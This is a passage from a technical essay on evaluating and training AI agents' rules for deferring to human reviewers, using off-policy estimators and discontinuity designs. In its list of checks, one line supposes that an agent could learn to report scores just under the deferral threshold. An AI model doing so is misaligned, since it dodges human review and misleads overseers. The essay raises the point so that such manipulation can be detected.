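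These effects are large, but how much of them rests on recorded outcomes depends on whom the algorithm would release. If it jails some people whom lenient judges released, records show what those people did after release. But cutting jailing by 41.9% means releasing many people whom judges jailed. The lenient judges' cases can stand in for some of them, but the outcomes for people whom even those judges would have jailed are unknown, and estimating them takes further assumptions. The results also come from simulations, in which no judge used the algorithm. In the Dane County experiment, judges did receive recommendations from a different algorithm, and their decisions did not improve significantly.

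A later criticism is that judges alone don't decide who goes free. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a judge may set bail at an amount the defendant can't raise, and the defendant may then stay in jail. The release rate therefore depends partly on defendants' finances. A judge may seem bad at assessing risk because poor defendants stayed in jail while richer, riskier ones made bail. If an algorithm does better than this judge at the same release rate, part of the improvement comes from avoiding the effects of bail rather than from assessing risk better than the judge. An agent's log can have a similar problem if a reviewer approves a refund and the payment provider then rejects it, so the shop should record separately whether the refund was approved and whether it was paid.

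### Tighter bounds from several reviewers

Random assignment also improves the worst-case bounds from the previous section. If each reviewer gets a random share of the deferred requests, letting all the agent's proposals go ahead would give the same success rate in every share, apart from sampling error. Each reviewer's record gives a range for that rate, and the true rate must lie where all the ranges overlap.

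Suppose chance had split the 2,000 deferred refund requests between a lenient reviewer and a strict one. The totals below match the original log.

| Reviewer | Requests | Approved | Approved and ended well | Possible success rate if all proposals had gone ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1,000 | 800 | 700 | 70% to 90% |
| Strict | 1,000 | 400 | 380 | 38% to 98% |
| Both together | 2,000 | 1,200 | 1,080 | 54% to 94% |

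Knowing who reviewed each request narrows the pooled range to 70% to 90%, because the lenient reviewer's requests are a random sample of the whole. The deferred requests ended well 90% of the time, so deferring them gained between 0 and 20 percentage points before the cost of review, compared with the earlier range of −4 to +36. Sampling error widens the range by two or three points at each end. This is a large improvement, and the shop only has to record each reviewer's name and assign requests at random to get it.

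The strict reviewer adds nothing in this example, because the wider range contains the narrower one. But if only 280 of the strict reviewer's 400 approvals had ended well, at most 88% of all the proposals could have succeeded, rather than 90%.

The shop can learn more if it makes a stronger assumption, that the strict reviewer would refuse everything the lenient one refuses, plus some more. Then the lenient reviewer's 400 extra approvals are the proposals on which the two would disagree. They brought 320 extra successes, so these proposals succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 90% for approved proposals overall. Economists often use this reasoning with court data and call it the judges design.

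This assumption, called monotonicity, is doubtful when reviewers think differently. One may be suspicious of claims about broken goods and relaxed about lost parcels, and another the reverse. The 400 is then the number of proposals only one of them would approve minus the number only the other would, and the 80% does not describe any actual group of requests. Researchers often rely on a weaker version, average monotonicity, which roughly requires that, across all judges, every case be more likely to get the lenient treatment from the more lenient ones. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* shows with a theoretical model that even this can fail when judges differ in their preferences, their prior beliefs or how they read evidence. Neither contraction nor the narrower bounds in the table depend on monotonicity.

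The same variation can be used for training. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the decision-maker's identity as an instrument, meaning a variable that affects the decision but has no other effect on the outcome. Depending on the other assumptions made, this gives either a classifier's exact error rate or a range for it, and training can minimize either. The experiment used a lending dataset with complete labels and hid some of them by simulating ten loan officers, whose decisions depended partly on a variable the learner couldn't see. A program assigned the officers at random, so the experiment doesn't test how the method performs when a real office assigns cases less randomly.

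Reviewer leniency can fail as an instrument in a way that matters for agents, because reviewers who approve more may also be better or worse at handling the requests they refuse. If the shop then compares the final results of all requests, the comparison reflects the reviewers' skill as well as their leniency.

### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

All of this concerns requests that the agent deferred. To find out whether it should have deferred them, the shop needs to compare them with requests the agent executed.

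Suppose the agent computes a deferral score between 0 and 1 for each request and defers at 0.60 or above. There is then no overlap, because requests with the same score are always handled the same way. But requests scoring 0.59 and 0.61 are nearly alike, and only the second goes to a human. A regression discontinuity design compares outcomes just above and just below such a cutoff. The design dates from a 1960 study of how public recognition affects students, and Palomba and colleagues apply it to deferral.

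Write K for the score and κ for the threshold. The effect of deferring at the threshold is

lim (k ↓ κ) E[ Y | K = k ] − lim (k ↑ κ) E[ Y | K = k ] = E[ Y(defer) − Y(act) | K = κ ].

The two terms on the left are the average outcome of deferred cases as the score falls toward the threshold and the average outcome of executed cases as the score rises toward it. The log contains both. The right-hand side is the gain from deferring at the threshold, before costs.

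To estimate the effect of deferring at the threshold, an analyst fits a line to the outcomes on each side, giving more weight to cases close to the threshold, and compares the two lines there. Suppose the success rate of executed requests falls as the score rises, reaching 84% at the threshold of 0.60, and the line for deferred requests starts at 91%. Deferring then raises the success rate at the threshold by 7 points. If a review costs the equivalent of 5 points, the net gain is 2 points, and the shop should defer slightly more requests.

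The equation holds if both averages, for acting and for deferring, change smoothly with the score around the threshold. This continuity assumption can replace overlap, but only at that score. It fails if something else also changes there. For example, if the shop emails every customer whose request scores 0.60 or more to apologize for a delay, the jump measures the combined effect of the review and the email.

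Palomba and colleagues consider a sudden change in the model's behavior at the threshold unlikely. They worry more about the humans, who might try harder on cases they know a model has deferred, and cite a 2022 experiment in which telling people about the deferral changed their accuracy on some cases. This isn't a problem if the shop wants to know the result of handing a request over, because the extra effort is part of that result. But if reviewers see the score and skim requests barely above the threshold, they will review a request scoring 0.61 differently when the shop lowers the threshold to 0.55, and the old estimate will no longer apply.

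Nobody can test continuity directly, because it involves outcomes that are missing. Palomba and colleagues recommend three checks that can show it to be false:

- Count the cases just above and just below the threshold. A pile-up on one side suggests that somebody is adjusting scores. An agent trained to finish tasks quickly could learn to report scores just under 0.60.
- Look for jumps in things that deferral cannot have affected, such as the order value or the age of the customer's account.
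- Run the same analysis at a false threshold, say 0.40, where nothing changes. A jump there makes the one at 0.60 less believable.

Passing all three doesn't prove the assumption.

### Tests on seven deferral systems

If developers can rerun a model on the cases it deferred, they don't need the threshold comparison, because they can measure the effect of deferring directly. The usual accuracy comparison dilutes that effect, because the executed cases count toward the average but contribute no difference:

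accuracy of the system − accuracy of the model alone = (n₁ / n) × effect on deferred cases,

where n₁ of the n cases were deferred. Anyone who has the two accuracies and the share deferred can therefore recover the effect by division, without seeing a single prediction.

Palomba and colleagues tried both approaches, rerunning the model and comparing cases at the threshold, on seven deferral systems and five datasets. One dataset was synthetic, and the others consisted of everyday images, galaxy photographs, social media posts and chest X-rays. They set nine thresholds for each system, at which the model kept from 10% to 90% of cases.

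When all the model's answers were available, deferral usually looked worthwhile. When the best system deferred only the top tenth of cases by score, the human was 42 points more accurate than the model on those cases in the synthetic data and about 27 points more accurate on the everyday images. On galaxies, deferring made results worse at many thresholds and produced no significant gain at any. On the X-rays, the best result was a gain of 21 points, but a single average for all deferred cases would have hidden that the gain was up to 26 points for male patients and smaller and not significant for female patients.

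Without the model's answers on deferred cases, the synthetic data still gave a clear pattern.

| Share of synthetic cases the model kept | Human's accuracy minus the model's, at the threshold | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −36 points | The system defers too much |
| 40% to 50% | No significant difference | About right |
| 60% | +49 points | The system defers too little |

The whole system was most accurate when the model kept between 40% and 50% of cases, which is also where the effect at the threshold was close to zero. This is expected if reviews are free, because at the best threshold it then makes no difference whether the model or a reviewer handles the marginal case. If reviews aren't free, the effect at the best threshold should equal the cost of a review.

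Many of the estimates on real data were not significant. A few on the galaxy images were significantly negative, and one system on the social media posts showed a gain of 35 points when it deferred a tenth of them. Palomba and colleagues suggest two reasons why many estimates weren't significant. The real test sets were small (about 900 to 5,000 cases, compared with 10,000 in the synthetic one), and on some datasets the human and the model may have been about equally good near the threshold. The researchers also corrected for several hundred tests at once, so a result counted as significant only if its p-value was below 0.000075. A shop that examines one threshold for one agent wouldn't need such a strict correction.

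It would still need a lot of data. With 300 requests close enough to the threshold on each side, a plain comparison of 91% with 84% has a margin of error of about 5 points, and fitting sloped lines makes it wider. The shop could just about conclude that deferring helps at the threshold, but not that it helps by more than the 5 points needed to justify a review.

The tests also don't address the behavioral worry. The human answers came from a synthetic expert or existing annotations, so no annotator was responding to a deferral.

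### Requirements for an agent deployment

To use differences between reviewers, an organization has to assign deferred cases at random, or nearly at random, and record who reviewed each one. Giving the next case to the next free reviewer may be close enough to random within a single shift, but not if senior staff take the difficult cases, reviewers can pick from a list, or the night shift gets different customers. The organization can partly check this by comparing reviewers' caseloads, which should have similar order values and risk scores. Contraction also requires reviewers to have different approval rates, so it won't work if all of them approve about 60% of proposals.

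The threshold comparison requires a record of each case's score when the agent decided, the threshold in force at that moment, and the version of the agent. Palomba and colleagues note that the ranking of the scores is enough if the exact values are missing. Scores recomputed with a newer model are not a substitute, because they would put some cases on the wrong side of the threshold. If a language-model agent states its confidence only in round numbers, there may be many cases at 0.5 and 0.6 but none in between, and the comparison is then no longer between nearly identical cases.

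The result is harder to interpret when a task has several steps. An agent that scores 0.59 on its third step, just below the threshold, continues but may defer on the fifth. The jump at the threshold therefore measures the effect of deferring now compared with continuing under the current rule, including any later deferral. This is useful for deciding whether to intervene earlier, but it isn't the effect of deferring compared with never deferring.

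Even a precise estimate justifies only small moves of the threshold. An estimate at a threshold of 0.60 may support lowering it to 0.58, but it provides no evidence about requests that score 0.30, where the agent may nearly always be right or a human may catch a kind of error that the score misses. If we also assume that a small move wouldn't change the relationship between score and outcome, the slopes on either side of the threshold indicate whether the gain grows or shrinks with that move.

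Past changes to the threshold can widen the range of scores for which both choices have outcomes. Suppose the shop deferred at 0.50 in spring and at 0.60 in summer, with the same agent and similar reviewers. Requests between 0.50 and 0.60 then went to humans in spring and to the agent in summer, so both choices have outcomes across that interval. Palomba and colleagues describe this extension and its conditions, chiefly that outcomes depend on the score in a similar way in both periods. A shop that replaced the agent's model in June, or that gets most of its fraud in summer, can't assume this. To learn about requests far from any threshold it has used, a shop would have to start deferring some of them, preferably at random.

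## Estimating a new deferral rule's value by reweighting logged cases

If an agent's choice to defer is partly random, the shop can use cases logged under the old rule to estimate how well a new rule would work before using it. This is a form of off-policy evaluation. The shop takes the logged cases where the old rule made the same choice the new rule would, and gives each one enough weight to stand in for similar cases that went the other way. Unlike a comparison at the threshold, this method can cover every score, but only if the shop knows how likely the old rule was to make each choice.

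### Inverse propensity weighting

Suppose the shop receives 100 similar requests about late parcels, and the agent defers each one at random with probability 0.2. It defers 20, and 18 of those end well. It executes the other 80, and 64 of those end well.

Each deferred request represents five requests, so it gets a weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5. Each executed request gets a weight of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. If the shop had deferred all 100, an estimated 18 × 5 / 100 = 90% would have ended well. If the agent had handled all 100, an estimated 64 × 1.25 / 100 = 80% would have ended well.

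So far the weights only reproduce the success rates of the two groups, but they matter when the shop defers some kinds of request more often than others. Suppose it also receives 100 complicated requests and defers those with probability 0.8.

| Kind of request | Probability of deferral | Deferred and ended well | Executed and ended well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.2 | 18 of 20 | 64 of 80 |
| Complicated | 0.8 | 56 of 80 | 10 of 20 |
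| Both together | – | 74 of 100 | 74 of 100 |

With the weights, always deferring gives (18 × 5 + 56 × 1.25) / 200 = 80%, and always acting gives (64 × 1.25 + 10 × 5) / 200 = 65%. Deferring therefore gains 15 points, but the unweighted totals show no difference because most of the deferred requests were complicated. The same log gives an estimate of (64 × 1.25 + 56 × 1.25) / 200 = 75% for a rule that defers only the complicated requests.

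In general, let p(d | x) be the propensity, the probability that the logging rule makes choice d on a case with recorded features x. To evaluate a new rule r, give each logged case the weight

w = 1 / p(D | x) if D = r(x), and w = 0 otherwise,

and then average the weighted outcomes:

V̂(r) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ · Yᵢ

Here Y already includes the cost of the review if the shop deferred the case. To see why this works, take a kind of case that the new rule would defer. The log contains Y(defer) for a share p(1 | x) of these cases, each with weight 1 / p(1 | x), so on average they contribute

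p(1 | x) · E[ Y(defer) | x ] / p(1 | x) = E[ Y(defer) | x ].

The propensity cancels as long as it isn't zero. The calculation also assumes no hidden confounders, which is true by design if a random number generator made the choice and the log stores the features it used.

The shop doesn't need the reviewers' unlogged reasons for refusing proposals to estimate the new rule's value, because Y(defer) includes whatever a reviewer does after the handover. Those reasons would matter if the shop wanted to evaluate a change in how reviewers decide, because it would then need the probability of each refusal.

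Weighting can't make up for a small sample. The 90% for the simple requests comes from only 20 cases and has a margin of error of about 13 points. The 10-point difference between deferring and acting has a margin of about 16 points, so these 100 requests alone don't show that deferring helps.

### Outcome models and the doubly robust estimator

The shop could instead train a model q̂(x, d) that predicts the outcome from a case's features and the choice made, and average its predictions for the new rule's choices:

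V̂(r) = (1/n) Σᵢ q̂(xᵢ, r(xᵢ))

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) calls this the direct method. It uses every row and has no large weights, so its estimates vary little from sample to sample. But the model fits best where the log has the most data, which may not be where the new rule differs from the old one. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) adds that the resulting bias is generally hard to quantify from the data.

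The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and corrects them with the weighted cases:

V̂(r) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ q̂(xᵢ, r(xᵢ)) + wᵢ · ( Yᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, Dᵢ) ) ]

If a new rule deferred all 100 simple requests from the earlier example, 90% would end well. Suppose the model predicts only 70%. It then predicts 14 successes among the 20 requests that were deferred in the log, but there were 18. The correction is 5 × (18 − 14) / 100 = 20 points, which raises the estimate from 70% to 90%.

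If the model is right but the shop believes the propensity was 0.25, it uses a weight of 4, and weighting alone gives 18 × 4 / 100 = 72%. The doubly robust estimate is still 90%, because the model's predictions leave no error for the wrong weight to multiply. If the model and the weight are both wrong, the doubly robust estimate is 70% + 4 × (18 − 14) / 100 = 86%.

Dudík and colleagues proved that the bias is the average of a product. With p̂ for the assumed propensity and q for the true average outcome,

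bias = E[ (1 − p / p̂) · (q̂ − q) ],

where every term refers to the new rule's choice. In the example this is (1 − 0.2 / 0.25) × (0.70 − 0.90) = −0.04. The model alone was off by 20 points and weighting alone by 18, but the combination is off by only 4. If either component is exactly right, its factor is zero and the bias disappears.

The combined estimate can still be worse than the model alone. If the shop believed the propensity was 0.05, the model's error would be multiplied by 1 − 0.2 / 0.05 = −3, making the combined estimate 60 points too high.

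When software records the true propensities, the weighted estimate is already unbiased, so we add an outcome model to reduce noise. Dudík and colleagues tested this on nine classification datasets. For each example, they revealed the result of one randomly chosen answer and hid the rest, repeating the process 500 times. Weighting and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, but the doubly robust estimates varied less. The outcome model alone was much more biased. Even a perfect model can't remove all the noise, because the weights also magnify the random variation in individual outcomes.

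### Self-normalization and weight clipping

Small propensities produce large weights. Suppose the agent executes a random 2% of requests over $500 and defers the rest. Out of 1,000 such requests, it executes 20, and 16 of those end well. Each executed request has a weight of 1 / 0.02 = 50, so the estimated success rate for always executing is 16 × 50 / 1,000 = 80%. One more success would raise that estimate by 5 percentage points.

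The estimate can exceed 100%. If the agent had by chance executed 25 requests and 22 of them had ended well, the estimate would be (22 × 50) / 1,000 = 110%. Self-normalization prevents this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases, which gives (22 × 50) / (25 × 50) = 88%.

In exchange, the estimate is biased in small samples. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) describes the direction of this bias for a self-normalized doubly robust estimator. With a single logged sequence of decisions, the estimator estimates the value of the old rule, and as data accumulate it moves toward the value of the new one. A shop with little data may therefore underestimate the difference between the two rules.

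Accepting some bias to reduce variance is often worthwhile. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) measured this tradeoff for systems that rank items for users. For rankings of 14 items, self-normalizing a doubly robust estimator raised the squared bias from 0.25 to 1.0 but cut the variance from 128 to 5.6. In another test, with 32,000 logged rankings, the variance was much lower to begin with, and self-normalizing reduced the mean squared error only from 0.114 to 0.105.

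A shop may care less about the best estimate than about a value the new rule will almost certainly reach. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) gives a lower confidence bound on that value, using the self-normalized estimator. In the paper's tests, the bound was tighter than its main competitors and led to better choices between rules.

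Clipping caps the weights. With a cap of 10, one more success in the example raises the estimate by only 1 point, but the estimate falls from 80% to 16% because the 20 executed requests now stand for 200 requests instead of 1,000. Clipping distorts a doubly robust estimate less. If the model predicts a success rate of 75%, that amounts to 15 successes among the 20 executed requests, one fewer than the 16 observed. The capped correction is 10 × 1 / 1,000 = 1 point, which brings the estimate to 76%.

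*Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that the bias from clipping is at most the average variance of the weights divided by one less than the cap. Clipping therefore adds little bias when the new rule mostly makes choices that were common under the old one.

### Choices the logging rule never made

Most deferral rules involve no chance at all. A fixed threshold gives one choice a propensity of 1 and the other a propensity of 0, and no weight can make up for a choice that never appears in the log. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, derived the bias that results. For a choice between acting and deferring it is

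bias = −E[ u(x) · E[ Y(r(x)) | x ] ],

where u(x) is 1 if the logging rule never made the new rule's choice on cases like x, and 0 otherwise. In effect, the estimator gives each of these cases an outcome of zero.

Suppose the shop defers every request over $500 and wants to evaluate a rule that lets the agent act on requests up to $600. If 5% of requests fall between the two limits and the agent would succeed on 80% of them, the estimate is too low by 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A longer log reduces random error but doesn't remove this bias.

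The direction of the error depends on the scale. If the shop scores a good outcome as 0 and a bad one as −1, the missing cases count as successes, and the estimate is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01 too high. This is a particular danger with agents, because people naturally record the harm an agent does, such as lost money or deleted files, as a negative number and everything else as zero. Reweighting would then treat actions the agent has never taken as harmless and favor rules that allow them. Sachdeva and colleagues found that training a system on weighted outcomes gave much worse results when they shifted the rewards from a 0-to-1 scale to a −1-to-0 scale.

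As a check on the propensities, the average weight and the share of cases with a missing choice should add up to 1, apart from sampling error. In the $600 example, the average weight would be 0.95 because 5% of cases have a missing choice.

An outcome model can predict outcomes for the missing cases, but only by extrapolating. The doubly robust method can't correct those predictions because there are no logged outcomes to compare them with. When Sachdeva and colleagues gave the outcome model fewer features, the systems they trained with the doubly robust method became much less accurate.

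Worst-case bounds are safer. The shop can estimate the contribution of the other 95% of requests by weighting, then add between 0 and 5 points for the missing 5%. If the new rule reroutes only a few requests, the range may be narrow enough to use.

The same gap appears when humans make the choices. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) uses propensity weights to train a decision policy together with a router, and it needs a separate method for cases where the humans always chose the same action.

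### Estimating how a classifier would do without abstaining

Choe and colleagues applied the doubly robust estimator to classifiers that sometimes decline to answer. They treat each abstention as a prediction that the classifier could have made but the evaluator can't see. In one of their examples, a company offers a free image classifier that abstains on some images and a paid version that always answers. A customer wants to judge the paid version from the free one's answers.

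The quantity to estimate is the counterfactual score, the classifier's expected score if it could never abstain. For an agent that defers, this is E[Y(act)].

The score can be identified if there is no hidden confounder and there is overlap. Choe and colleagues prove that the first condition holds whenever the test data are independent of the training data, because a classifier without access to the right answer can't use it to decide when to abstain. Overlap means that every input has a chance of at least ε > 0 of getting an answer.

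Let R be 1 if the classifier abstains and 0 if it answers, let S be the score of its prediction, let π(x) be the probability that it abstains, and let μ(x) be the average score of the answers it does give on inputs like x. The estimator is

ψ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ μ̂(xᵢ) + (1 − Rᵢ) / (1 − π̂(xᵢ)) · ( Sᵢ − μ̂(xᵢ) ) ]

This is the doubly robust formula for a rule that always acts. The evaluator has to learn both μ̂ and π̂ from the data. Choe and colleagues fit them on one part of the data and apply them to another, then swap the parts, so they never correct a model using a case it was trained on.

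Choe and colleagues first tested the method on two simulated classifiers that abstained mostly on difficult inputs. Without abstaining, classifier A would have been right 86% of the time and B 74%. On the inputs they answered, A was right 86% of the time and B 81%, so B's abstentions hid much of the gap between them. The researchers drew 2,000 inputs, computed a 95% confidence interval for the true difference in accuracy without abstentions, and repeated this 1,000 times. A valid interval should miss the true difference about 5% of the time.

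| Method used to learn μ̂ and π̂ | Outcome model alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models | 100% missed | 76% missed | 100% missed |
| Random forest | 64% missed | 14% missed | 5% missed |
| Combination of several methods | 91% missed | 3% missed | 5% missed |

With the combination of methods, the doubly robust intervals were also half as wide as those from weighting alone. But the linear models could not represent where the classifiers abstained or how their scores varied. A doubly robust estimator can lose all its protection when both of its components are wrong, and with the linear models its interval failed every time.

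The intervals also needed overlap well above zero. They were valid when every input had at least a 20% chance of an answer, but below that they missed the true value too often. This threshold depends on the problem and should fall with more data, but occasional answers on the hardest inputs may not be enough.

In a second test, on 5,000 images from the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, Choe and colleagues could see the hidden predictions and check the results. In two comparisons, the classifiers made the same predictions but abstained differently, so the true difference was zero, and both intervals contained zero. In the third, the true difference was −0.029 on a scale where higher is better, and the interval ran from −0.051 to −0.028.

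One of the first two comparisons used fixed thresholds, which violates the overlap condition. Choe and colleagues explain that the method still gave the right answer because the two classifiers abstained on similar images and happened to have similar hidden scores on them. A shop can't assume that its own comparison will have these similarities.

The counterfactual score measures only the agent's performance. The shop can estimate the average gain on deferred cases by subtracting the agent's estimated score on those cases from the humans' logged results. Choe and colleagues describe an extension of this kind. To estimate what humans would have done with the executed cases, each of those cases must also have had some chance of being deferred.

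### Whether random deferral is practical

Palomba and colleagues object that random abstention is "impractical in the context of deferring systems". Adding randomness to a fixed threshold means knowingly sending some cases to the worse decision-maker.

Choe and colleagues anticipate this problem and propose a policy solution. A regulator could require vendors to give evaluators a version of the model that reveals the hidden decision in at least a fraction ε of the cases where it would abstain. The vendor and the evaluator would agree on ε, and the vendor wouldn't have to disclose the whole model.

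This works well for predictions, but the agent has to carry out an action to reveal its outcome. Suppose deferring raises the rate of good outcomes by 10 percentage points on the 2,000 deferred refund requests, and each review costs the equivalent of 5 points. If the agent instead executes a random 5% of them, the shop can expect to lose 10 good outcomes on those 100 requests but save reviews worth 5, which is a small net loss for the information gained. No shop would accept the same arrangement for a command that might delete its customer database, so reweighting suits actions that are easy to reverse or do little harm when they are wrong.

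Some language-model agents may already defer partly by chance, because they generate text by random sampling. Their actions can vary even with the setting meant to remove this randomness. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) restarted coding agents from saved points with that setting on. One of the two models departed from its earlier actions in more than 90% of restarts, and the other in about half.

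If the agent decides whether to defer in this way, the shop could estimate the propensity by rerunning the decision many times on the stored input, without acting on the results, and counting how often the agent defers. This requires the same model and serving software, and it doesn't help with requests that the agent always defers.

### Agents with many decision points

An agent that handles a whole product return may have ten chances to hand over: before it writes to the customer, before it books a courier, before it pays, and so on. The weight for a complete run is then a product with one ratio for each step:

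w = Πₜ [ P_new(aₜ | hₜ) / P_old(aₜ | hₜ) ]

Here hₜ is everything the agent has seen by step t, and aₜ is what it does next, which may be to hand over the case. The customer's replies and the courier's responses don't appear because their probabilities given the history are the same under both rules and cancel. If the shop changes only the deferral rule and keeps the same model, the probabilities of the agent's actions cancel too, leaving one ratio for each choice between continuing and handing over.

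Even these ratios quickly produce large weights when multiplied across a run. Suppose the old rule made ten choices per run, each at even odds. On average, only one run in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 would match a particular plan for all ten choices, and that run would have a weight of 1,024. A log of 10,000 runs would contain about ten matches. If nine of them ended well, the estimate would be roughly 90%, with a margin of error of nearly 20 points. With twenty choices, about one run in a million would match.

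The problem is milder for plans that hand over early, provided the human then finishes the job. For example, a plan to continue twice and hand over at the third point matches one run in eight. The problem is also milder when the new plan resembles the old rule. If the old rule made the planned choice with probability 0.9 at each step, 35% of runs would match over ten steps, each with a weight of about 2.9. Over fifty steps, only 0.5% would match, each with a weight of 194. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) cites a proof that, under some conditions, the variance must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

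One remedy is to weight each result only by the choices made before it. Jiang and Li describe this step-wise version, which helps when results arrive along the way. It does nothing for a shop that records a single result sixty days later. Their own contribution is a doubly robust estimator that starts at the last step and works backward:

V̂ₜ = v̂(hₜ) + ρₜ · ( yₜ + V̂ₜ₊₁ − q̂(hₜ, aₜ) )

ρₜ is the ratio for step t alone, and yₜ is any result that arrives at that step. q̂ is the model's prediction of the total result from step t onward if the agent does aₜ, and v̂ is the average of that prediction over the new rule's choices. The estimate is unbiased if the propensities are correct, and when the predictions are good, the large weights multiply only small errors. But Jiang and Li show that even with perfect predictions, the variance can remain large if the environment, such as customers' behavior,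 is unpredictable.

Thomas and Brunskill self-normalize this estimator and blend it with a purely model-based one, accepting some bias. In their simulations, the blended estimator often had errors orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier methods.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, avoid the product by weighting each situation by how often the new rule would reach it compared with the old one. Long runs then no longer get huge weights, but the method has to estimate these ratios. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) adds an outcome model, so the bias is greatly reduced if either the ratios or the model is accurate.

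The method works best when the same situations recur across runs. For a language-model agent, the situation includes the whole conversation so far, which almost never repeats exactly. The shop would have to reduce the conversation to a few features, such as the order value and whether the agent has already paid, and hope that nothing else matters.

This approach needs overlap too. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, point out that more logs from the same policy can't cover situations that policy never reaches. They added a limited number of test runs aimed at those situations, which improved the estimates in a grid world, a simulated lunar lander and a driving study based on Waymo's logs. They did not test language-model agents.

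### Evidence from language-model agents

Changing the agent's model makes reweighting much harder, because the probabilities of its actions no longer cancel. In Gonuguntla's experiments, coding agents worked on software problems for up to 50 steps, and a second model took over partway through. When it took over early, its first action differed from the logged one in about three quarters of runs. Gonuguntla concludes that the product of ratios would leave almost no usable data. Overlap also fails in practice, because an agent can write any text and the old model would almost never have written exactly what the new one does.

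She left testing weighted and doubly robust estimators to future work. Her logs of complete runs contained no switches between models. If they had included switches at random points and recorded the switching probabilities, an evaluator could have reweighted the runs using only those probabilities, without the probabilities of the text.

In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) also consider weights impractical for tasks with many turns. They assume that the evaluator doesn't know which policy produced the log. In their tests, their alternative, a learned simulation of the environment, ranked new agents more accurately than the classic estimators did. But those tests compared different agents, so they provide little evidence about a shop that keeps its agent and changes only the rule for when it hands over.

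Such a shop could also estimate the effect of changing one handover decision while leaving the rest of the rule alone. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), a method for training language-model agents, weights each token, or piece of text, by its own ratio instead of multiplying the ratios of a whole run. This corrects the choice at each logged point, but everything before and after still follows the old policy. With the same weighting for deferral, one changed decision in the log with ten even-odds choices would have a weight of 2 instead of 1,024. The estimate becomes less reliable as the shop changes more decisions at once, because the agent then reaches situations that were rare under the old rule.

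## Training an agent and its deferral rule from logged outcomes

Reweighting can estimate how well any deferral rule covered by the log would perform, so the shop could search for the rule with the highest estimate. That estimate will usually be too high, because a rule can rank first partly by luck. If ten rules would all succeed 85% of the time and each estimate has an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest estimate will average about 88%. The shop should therefore check the chosen rule on data not used in the search.

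The shop may also want to retrain the agent. The actions the agent should learn depend on which requests it will keep, and the requests it should keep depend on what it has learned. This is a reason to train the agent and its deferral rule together.

### Learning actions and deferrals from human decisions

Gao and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2021 and extended it in 2023. They start from a log in which humans decided every case. Suppose the refund shop has such a log from before it used an agent. Each row contains the features x of a request, the action a that a reviewer chose, and the outcome Y. The method fits three functions to it:

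- ĥ(a | x) estimates how often reviewers choose action a on requests like x. It is an ordinary classifier trained to predict their choices.
- π(a | x) is the agent's new policy, the probability that it chooses action a.
- r(x) is the deferral rule, or router. During training it is a probability between 0 and 1, and in use the system hands over whenever it exceeds 0.5.

Training adjusts π and r to maximize

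(1/n) Σᵢ [ r(xᵢ) · (Yᵢ − c) + (1 − r(xᵢ)) · ( π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / ĥ(aᵢ | xᵢ) ) · Yᵢ ]

The first term is the value of sending the request to a reviewer, minus the review cost c. A reviewer handled the request, so this outcome is in the log and needs no weight. The second term is the value of leaving the request to the agent. The log contains an outcome only for the action the reviewer chose, so the method weights that outcome by how much more or less often the agent would choose the same action than the reviewer would.

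Suppose reviewers give store credit on a quarter of such requests, and one request where a reviewer did so ended well. With a review cost of 0.05, sending that request to a reviewer counts as 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. Leaving it to an agent that always gives credit counts as 1 / 0.25 = 4, and leaving it to an agent that never does counts as 0. These extreme values average out over many similar requests.

Like any reweighting method, this one needs overlap and assumes no hidden confounders. It also assumes that reviewers will keep deciding as they did in the log. Gao and colleagues think this is likely because the human and the agent never interact in their system. In the refund shop, the reviewer sees the agent's proposal, so retraining the agent may also change what reviewers decide.

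### Two-stage and joint training

In two-stage training, the shop first trains the agent as if it would handle every request, then freezes it and trains the router. In joint training, the shop trains both at once. The difference matters when the agent's model is too simple to do well on every request.

In an extreme case, the agent must choose the same action for every request. Out of 100 requests, 60 concern lost parcels and 40 concern clothes in the wrong size.

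| Kind of request | Requests | Refund ends well | Store credit ends well | Reviewers' decisions end well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost parcel | 60 | 90% | 50% | 88% |
| Wrong size | 40 | 40% | 95% | 50% |

An agent trained alone learns to give refunds, because they end well 70 times out of 100 and store credit 68. The router then leaves lost-parcel cases to the agent and sends wrong-size cases to reviewers, who do slightly better on them. With 0.05 subtracted for each review, the team's total is 60 × 0.90 + 40 × 0.45 = 72.

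Joint training divides the work better. The agent learns to give store credit, which makes it worse overall but excellent on the wrong sizes, where reviewers do badly. Reviewers handle the lost parcels, and the team earns 60 × 0.83 + 40 × 0.95, or about 88. An agent that could tell the two kinds apart would earn 92 alone, so neither the reviewers nor joint training would add anything.

Gao and colleagues tested both versions on classification datasets converted into decision problems. A correct label earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0, and the learner saw only the reward for the label the human had chosen. Some of the humans were simulated, and others were crowd workers whose answers came with the dataset.

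| Dataset | Cost per human decision | Humans only | Agent only | Two-stage | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
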